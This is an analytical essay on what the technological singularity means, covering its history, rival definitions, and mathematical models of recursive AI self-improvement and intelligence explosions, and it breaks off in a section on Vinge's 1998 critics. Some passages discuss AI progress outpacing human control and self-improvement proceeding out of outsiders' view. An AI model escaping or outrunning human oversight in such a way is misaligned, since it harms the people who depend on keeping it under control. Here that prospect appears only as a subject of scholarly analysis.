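# Whether the Singularity Is a Technical Event or a Recognition Threshold

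## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines, or people enhanced by machines, surpass human intelligence and change starts to outpace people's ability to follow or control it. In 2026 several prominent figures in AI said it had arrived. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined what they meant.

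Two news reports on Clark's October 2026 lecture in Bangkok explained the singularity differently. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) described it as AI speeding up scientific discovery. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story, described it as AI development outpacing human control. The first could happen without the second, since AI might make scientific discovery much faster and still remain under human control.

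### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on electronic computing. In *John von Neumann*, published the year after von Neumann died, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. They discussed this as a point beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form the two men knew.

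Ulam's sentence is about progress in general and doesn't mention thinking machines, though later writers often cite it as von Neumann's prediction of the singularity. In it, progress only gives the *appearance* of approaching a singularity, which doesn't imply that there is one. Ulam was also paraphrasing, and he left it unclear whether the phrase was his or von Neumann's. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) records an "alleged definition" by von Neumann, about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", but those words are not in Ulam's account of the conversation.

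The focus on machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He never used the word "singularity".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* traces the earliest printed use in this sense to a short piece by Vinge in *Omni* in January 1983, though Vinge remembered trying the phrase out on a panel the year before. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the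 knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

Ten years later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways of getting there. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He knew Ulam's sentence, but von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

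The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience and changed its meaning again. In his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he more specifically expects nanotechnology to connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times their biological computing power. He calls this merger of people with AI the singularity and dates it to around 2045. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, but treats that as a step on the way. The same facts could therefore mean that Vinge's singularity has already happened and that Kurzweil's is still nearly twenty years away.

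### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0. If a quantity grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a fixed later date, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the quantity passes every finite bound before T. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth has no such singularity, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite at every date.

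Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", was narrower. In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, so its values nearby don't indicate a value at the point itself. Ulam may well have meant this, since on the next page he credited von Neumann with forecasting history by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and it cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. This reading is a guess about how two mathematicians talked, but it fits Ulam's sentence about a point beyond which human affairs could not continue.

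In physics, the word refers to the centre of a black hole, where in theory density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. Stephen Hawking wrote, in a line the Long Now Foundation quotes, that "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. The event horizon surrounds the centre at some distance. Light and matter can cross it only inwards, so nobody outside can see past it.

Writers on technology helped themselves to different parts of this picture:

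- Vinge took the opacity. He pinned it on the black hole's centre, although it is the horizon that hides things from an outside observer.
- Kurzweil also wanted an image for incomprehension, but only for people as they are now, since he expects them to improve their minds fast enough to adapt. He disowns the infinity outright.
- Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, used the horizon in both its aspects, as a limit on sight and as a point of no return.
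- The philosopher Nick Bostrom picked out something else again in 2026. As Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports, he compared the moment to falling into a black hole because it may be impossible to know from the inside when the crossing happens.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks instead of in one specialty. Definitions differ on how many tasks it must handle and which people it must match. Shivam reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI was effectively here, while Marcus holds AGI to the standard of the best human experts and finds current systems far short of it.

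Superintelligence is a higher standard. Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious.

Recursive self-improvement is a process, not tied to any fixed level of capability, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. If this greatly speeds up AI progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. Shivam calls recursive self-improvement a threshold that people can in principle check, because a system is either doing it or not. In practice the line is blurrier. In 2025 Altman described a "larval version" of the process, which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy, and there are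 many possible stages between the two.

The definitions of AGI, self-improvement and superintelligence don't require them to arrive in that order, although people usually describe them that way. A system with large gaps in its abilities might still be good enough at AI research to start the self-improvement loop.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who advocates the intelligence explosion view, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a mild core claim and a strong one.

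| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new arrivals with fair precision |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
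| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors and more powerful chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. On the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can foresee that world. The forecaster also assumes that the old pace holds, but on the strong explosion claim, progress would by then be running at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Yudkowsky does not spell out how the strong event-horizon and explosion claims conflict with each other, but they do, because anyone who knows that intelligence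 will surge up to the physical limits already knows something about what lies beyond the horizon.

Yudkowsky also wanted a singularity thesis to have premises and a conclusion, so he rejected definitions such as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest", from which nothing seems to follow. That requirement is useful, but he is less convincing when he places Vinge in the event horizon school. Vinge's 1993 essay also describes superhuman minds creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and Danaylov reasonably objects that Vinge belongs equally to the explosion school.

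Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cut the subject finer and found nine meanings in the literature:

1. accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and takes the economy and society with it;
2. self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
3. an intelligence explosion;
4. the emergence of superintelligence;
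5. a prediction horizon, past which people cannot foresee events;
6. a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman or artificial minds succeeding humanity;
7. a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together until there is a crisis;
8. an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down;
9. infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people find plausible.

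The first and eighth are nearly opposites. Sandberg adds that writers differ over whether the singularity is local or global, whether it is fast or slow, and whether what matters is a moment, a process or a long historical trend. He also regrets the word "singularity", because it has led people to assume that the idea requires a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical.

Eight of the nine meanings concern what happens to technology, minds or society, and the fifth concerns what people can know. None concerns what people *judge* to have happened. Sandberg comes closest with a model he calls linear takeover, which formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt. But people are bad at telling apart degrees of intelligence well below their own, so the apparent intelligence of machines grows as the exponential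 of that line. If the human level is 10 on the underlying scale, a machine at 5 is halfway there but looks less than one per cent as intelligent as a person. Machines therefore seem stuck for years and then suddenly shoot past people, though they actually overtake them at a steady pace.

Eden, who had spent years editing other people's arguments on the subject, looked for what the careful accounts have in common and arrived at a formula: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. A definition he published with co-authors in 2013 had left out superintelligence because they took it as implied. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which might last hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that measures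 such as IQ lose their meaning.

The formula helps Eden show exactly where the physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, disagrees with believers in the singularity. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones in cosmic evolution. Eden also warns that the formula covers two very different prospects, artificial superintelligence and the amplification of human minds. People mostly fear the first and mostly hope for the second. But the formula looks too narrow, because Sandberg's linear takeover needs no acceleration. The term "discontinuity" is also too broad, because Eden uses it both for a break in the course of history and for a limit on what people can foresee or understand, and these need not coincide.

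### Where human judgement comes in

The question is whether the singularity is a technical event that people may or may not notice, or a threshold that they help create by recognising it. The answer depends on which of at least three possible roles human judgement plays.

On the capability account, the singularity is a fact about what machines can do, whether or not anyone notices. People's judgements can be evidence of that fact, but they don't make it true. In October 2026 OpenAI put online 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through the proofs. Whatever they conclude about how the model compares with them was already true or false on the day the papers appeared. Judgement is also only evidence on the foresight account, which places the singularity at the point past which people can no longer predict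 or understand events. That account depends on people's actual abilities rather than their opinions of them, since forecasters who had lost all ability to see ahead might still publish forecasts with perfect confidence.

People's judgement can also be part of the event itself. A slang term becomes an English word when enough speakers treat it as one, so it can't have become one earlier without anyone noticing. On the recognition account, the singularity likewise happens when people judge that machines have surpassed them, and not before.

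Finally, the belief that the singularity has arrived can itself change society. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that they had been "operating on that basis" ever since. A company that believes this may hire, spend and plan differently even if the belief is false. If enough companies and governments did the same, expectation alone could produce a sudden change in society, or a social singularity, much as depositors can bring down a sound bank by expecting it to fail.

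One belief can have more than one of these roles. Stripe counted a surge in new businesses among the signs of the singularity, with sign-ups to its service up 50 per cent in a year. Kahn links the surge to AI tools that let one person run a firm alone. But some founders may also have started companies because they had heard that the singularity was here, and Stripe's figures don't distinguish them from founders who started because of the tools.

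## The singularity as runaway machine self-improvement

Proponents of the capability account usually identify the singularity with recursive self-improvement that the people who started it can no longer control. Good gave the argument in one paragraph of his 1966 paper, and most later versions correct or extend it.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good's ultraintelligent machine, by definition, designs machines better than any person can. Since people designed the first one, it could presumably design a machine better than itself, and that successor would be an even better designer. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

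The definition guarantees only the first improvement. A machine that is better at design than its makers can improve on their best design, but the premises don't establish how much better the next machine will be, or the one after that. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the machines can keep improving forever without improving much overall. Good's "unquestionably" therefore depends on a claim about the size of successive gains, and most of the later dispute is about that claim.

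Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), for instance, ends the quotation one sentence earlier. Only the benefit depends on the condition. A machine that didn't tell its makers how to control it could still design its successor, so the explosion could go ahead with nobody in control of it.

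In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers breaks the argument into steps that a critic can accept or reject separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse.

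1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

The timescales are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to get ever more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.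 Good left this claim unstated, and Chalmers accepts that an opponent can attack it.

The proportionality thesis requires less than people often think. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than its parent, on some agreed scale, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. At six months a generation, that takes less than 25 years, which is still "soon after" in Chalmers's sense. This is ordinary exponential growth, which reaches AI++ without any increase in the growth rate, so showing that a finite-time singularity is impossible doesn't refute Chalmers.

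Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers counts disasters such as wars, a lack of inclination on the part of people or machines, and active prevention as defeaters. A government ban on automated AI research would be active prevention. A shortage of good ideas would not be a defeater, since it would limit the capacity itself and make the third premise false. Without this distinction, the phrase "absent defeaters" could excuse any failure of the prediction.

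### A definition that needs no observer

These arguments don't depend on anyone's opinion. People who hold the capability account prefer this partly because machines could pass the threshold in secret. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so much of AI research could be automated without outsiders seeing it. If the definition depended on public recognition, the event would be dated to the leak or press release that disclosed it.

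Runaway self-improvement is comparable to criticality in a nuclear reactor. A reactor goes critical when each fission sets off, on average, one further fission, whatever its operators believe. The operators can check this with instruments, and they can be wrong about it. If the singularity is defined in this way, people who declare it can be wrong too. Clark, whom Kahn lists among those who declared it in 2026, co-wrote Chan's paper, which puts the gains from automated AI research below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though probably approaching it.

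Physicists know exactly which quantity has to pass 1 for a nuclear chain reaction to grow, but the account of runaway self-improvement has no equivalent yet. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they concede that it is tricky to make this definition precise enough to measure. The mathematical models are attempts to find such a quantity.

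### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, measured somehow. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and r settles how strongly present capability feeds back into progress. For any r other than 1, the solution is

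A^(1 − r) = A₀^(1 − r) + (1 − r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level. When r is greater than 1, the last term is negative, so the right side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite date. But A^(1 − r) is now 1 divided by a positive power of A, and it can reach zero only if A becomes infinite. That date is the finite-time singularity.

A rule about doublings makes the cases easier to compare. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With A starting at 1 and k set to 1:

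| r | A at time t | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | twice as long as the last |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | about 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | e^t | as long as the last |
| 1.39 | 1/(1 − 0.39t)^2.56 | about 76 per cent as long as the last |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | half as long as the last |

Below 1, capability keeps rising without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, even at 1.001, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, though that date may be distant.

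The value of r comes from a contest between two effects that economists have long studied in human research. In the standard equation,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to labour, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β unless more researchers make up for it, so growth slows with a fixed human workforce.

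Full automation changes what L is. If A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, then doubling A lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, and L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L turns the right side into a constant times A^(1 + λ − β), so

r = 1 + λ − β

Progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers each improvement makes possible outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement. Chan and colleagues state the same threshold using the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. The two quantities called r pass 1 together but generally differ elsewhere.

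### A worked date for the infinity

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. These values give an exponent r of 1.39. The ratio λ/β, 1.386, is close to r only because β is close to 1.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use these figures to work out when the equation reaches infinity. The solution above gives a blow-up time of 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the growth rate at the start. Recent estimates have software improvements alone doubling the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. A quantity doubling at that pace grows at ln 2/4.5, or about 0.154 a month. Then

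1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

The 4.5-month figure sets only the initial growth rate. Growth accelerates immediately, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity at 19 months instead.

Chan and colleagues give a figure of about 17 months, which is easy to confuse with this one. It is the time until AI progress is ten times as fast as now, when a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They calculate it using a true first doubling of 4.5 months, so it belongs with the calculation that reaches infinity at 19 months. By the tenfold mark, A has risen roughly 370-fold. The rest of the rise, from there to infinity, happens in the last two months, which is a good reason not to take those months literally.

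Li and colleagues call their dates illustrations, not forecasts. The dates are very sensitive to r. If r is 1.10 instead of 1.39, progress that starts at the same pace reaches infinity after about five and a half years, and if r is 0.99, it never does. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges for the ratio λ/β are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Li and colleagues also prove that if r might be arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even on the assumption that r is above 1 and the infinity is therefore certain to come.

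The timing also depends on luck, because improvements arrive at random moments in their version of the model. If each raises A by 1 per cent, nine runs in ten blow up between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and the acceleration is harder to spot early.

The estimate of λ deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues raise a problem that may help explain the high value. Computing power grew alongside the workforce in the period behind the estimates, so the figure for labour may include some of the effect of computing power. Capping λ at 1 while keeping its ratio to β lowers β to about 0.72 and moves the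 date from 16.7 months to about 23. Capping λ without changing β would put r at 0.99 and remove the infinity, but this would be unfair because the two were estimated together.

### Why the length of each round matters

Ord asks whether the infinity depends on the particular equation. If the speed of progress is any function f(A) of capability A, climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). Provided that f(A) stays positive on the way up, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if this integral is finite, and never reaches it otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

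Growth can beat every exponential and still fail the condition. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but so slowly that the integral diverges. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, but it is finite at every date. The equation could arise if each artificial researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he couldn't see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

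Functions like A log A fill only a narrow gap between the exponential and the explosive cases, so that correction alone would matter little. Ord's second point is a stronger objection to the infinity. The equations treat self-improvement as continuous, but a real loop goes in rounds. Someone or something has to design, train, test and deploy each system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

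The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 in which generation time shrinks. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the series

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

adds up to 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit in before then. If every round takes two years, however, there are only two doublings in the first 4 years and ten in the first 20.

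| Round | Speed afterwards | Length if rounds halve | Total time if rounds halve | Total time if rounds stay at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | 20 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | 40 years |

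The difficulty is that each round must take half as long as the one before, so by the twentieth round the machines have only two minutes to invent, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same amount of time, capability stays finite at any date, even if each round multiplies it by a million, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that an infinity requires both that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are still too long, because their sum grows without limit. Rounds that shrink only slightly faster are short enough, and then even small, dwindling gains can produce an infinity, as long as their sum has no bound.

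Li and colleagues reach a matching result by a different method. They add a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, and growth no longer becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay. With the estimates from Chan's paper, the total number of doublings grows in the long run by about 39 per cent over each delay period, which is still far faster than exponential growth.

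Training time can limit how short a round of self-improvement is. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs now take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, and better methods may shorten the training itself. Ord lists improvement loops that range from seconds, for a change to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops alter only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly while the rest stays the same.

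If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the explosion has a different shape. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed, then accelerates as machines take over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, progress settles into a much steeper exponential, and it finally levels off as capability nears some ceiling. This is still an intelligence explosion, but without a finite-time singularity. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

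### What the infinity fails to name

None of these writers expects anything to become infinite. Ord treats an infinity in a model as physicists often do, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before the predicted date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a famous example in *Science*, a formula that fitted two thousand years of world population. It put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and they calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that day.

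Their formula corresponds to the growth equation with r close to 2. The fit was reasonable, since the growth rate of the human population had risen with the population's size for a very long time, perhaps because more people have more ideas about how to feed themselves. But growth rates peaked in the decade after the paper appeared, as families in one country after another had fewer children. The formula gives nearly 7 billion people for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion, and more than 25 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. It was therefore failing decades before the date at which it reaches infinity, and the paper's margin of error, about five and a half years either way, was too small to account for this. A model of AI progress could likewise fit well for years and then diverge from events long before it reaches infinity, and the date of the infinity doesn't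 indicate when that would happen.

In the worked example, A is the efficiency of software, so its growth to infinity represents a growing supply of artificial researchers, not how capable any of them is. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as the more exact term. Current methods work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make such systems excel at tasks where a computer can't check the answer.

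Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly. For example, as a machine's accuracy on a set of tasks rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 and finally to 100, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity. This means only that the machine no longer makes mistakes on those tasks.

So the capability account needs a threshold other than the infinity, and there are at least three candidates. Its proponents could date the singularity from when the feedback becomes strong enough to accelerate progress, when progress reaches some multiple of its old speed, or when AI++ arrives. In the worked example, the first happens at month 0 and a tenfold speed-up at about month 17, while AI++ corresponds to no particular value of A. Even with an observer-free definition, proponents have to specify which threshold they mean. Otherwise they can agree on every measurement and still disagree by years about the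 date.

### The case from diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh disputed the claim about successive gains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He observed that AI projects tend to make easy progress at first and then struggle. He also pointed out that a system can improve forever and still stay below a low limit. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, for example, the system's intelligence never exceeds twice its original level. Solomonoff applies the same halving to the time each round takes, which fits infinitely many rounds into 4 years. If both patterns held, the machine would double its intelligence within 4 years and then stop improving.

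Walsh's example refutes Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that gains actually halve. Gains that shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would also be diminishing returns, and their total has no limit. Even if there is a ceiling, it could be high enough to get from AI+ to AI++, which is all the room Chalmers's conclusion requires.

Walsh also objects that speed is not intelligence, since speeding up a dog's brain would not produce a dog that plays chess, and that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. These objections are stronger against the models than against Good, whose definition covers both points by including skill at design. But the definition can't show that anyone will build a machine that meets it, and models that count efficient copies of an existing system come close to treating speed as intelligence.

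*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of AI improvement. Greater capability lets AI systems take on more kinds of research task, and greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on the tasks they can already do. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the burden of proof lies with believers, because their claim requires growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He finds their support for this thin and gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold up a whole process,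 and physical limits eventually stop any growth. In many fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance.

The usual reply to the first point is that the equation already includes it through β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The question is whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. In chip-making the researchers were people, whose numbers grow slowly, but artificial researchers could multiply as fast as the software improves. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the empirical estimates that this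 feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

That is a good answer to the claim that an explosion is impossible because new ideas get harder to find, but a weaker answer to Thorstad's demand for *sustained* acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI nears its limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The historical estimates are also based on human teams, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold for enormous numbers of researchers.

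In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues from experiments with many AI agents working in parallel that adding agents solves more problems sooner but soon stops helping with harder ones. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This suggests that more agents sometimes do help with hard problems, but one success doesn't show how much worse a smaller team would have done.

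Slow steps in AI research are a separate obstacle to runaway self-improvement. If a tenth of the work always takes as long as it does now, research can never run at more than ten times its current speed, even if the rest becomes instantaneous. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. In one of its simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. This answers Thorstad's point only if no part of the work stays permanently slow.

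Computing power for experiments may be the hardest constraint to overcome. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for it. Labour can do so in the paper's basic model, but not in a second model that allows for experiments having to grow with the largest AI systems. In that model the two are complements, so extra researchers soon run short of computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues interpret the second result as ruling out an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in this way, but they don't know whether that condition holds.

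Physical limits are the weakest of Thorstad's reasons. They show that growth must stop somewhere, which nobody in the dispute denies, and a ceiling far above human ability would still leave room for AI++. The linear returns to computing power are harder to assess, because whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Those ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

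Estimates differ on whether the whole loop would pass the threshold at which it sustains itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that even with fully autonomous AI researchers, the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The central estimates in Chan's paper put the loop above the threshold already, once automation is complete. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49 per cent of runs. In these simulations, capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is very close to the threshold. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

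## The singularity as the limit of human foresight

On the foresight account, it matters less whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. Vinge expected runaway self-improvement, but his argument about foresight requires only that the minds shaping events become more intelligent than the people trying to forecast those events.

### Why a forecaster's models would fail

Vinge's 1993 argument starts from people's ability to think ahead. Other animals can adapt and invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run such simulations much faster still, and Vinge concluded that their world would differ from the human past as much as people differ from the lower animals.

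Forecasters rely on mentally simulating other people. Someone forecasting the next twenty years of an industry can often predict what its engineers, investors and customers will do because they think much as the forecaster does. If the engineers are far cleverer than the forecaster, the method fails for their inventions, the most important part of the forecast, because foreseeing an invention in detail more or less requires inventing it.

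Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. In the 1983 *Omni* piece, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he described "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a posthuman era, and now even interplanetary ones did. These accounts are evidence about what writers could imagine if they took superhuman minds seriously, but not evidence that such minds were coming.

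Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs in more than speed. Speed alone would invalidate most forecasts, because a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. But people could still understand such a mind, because it would think as they do. Vinge's claim that the future would be opaque therefore depends mostly on strong superhumanity, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely.

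### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to contribute to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge was used to hearing that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but these critics objected more often to his claim that the world beyond the singularity was unknowable. He had told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

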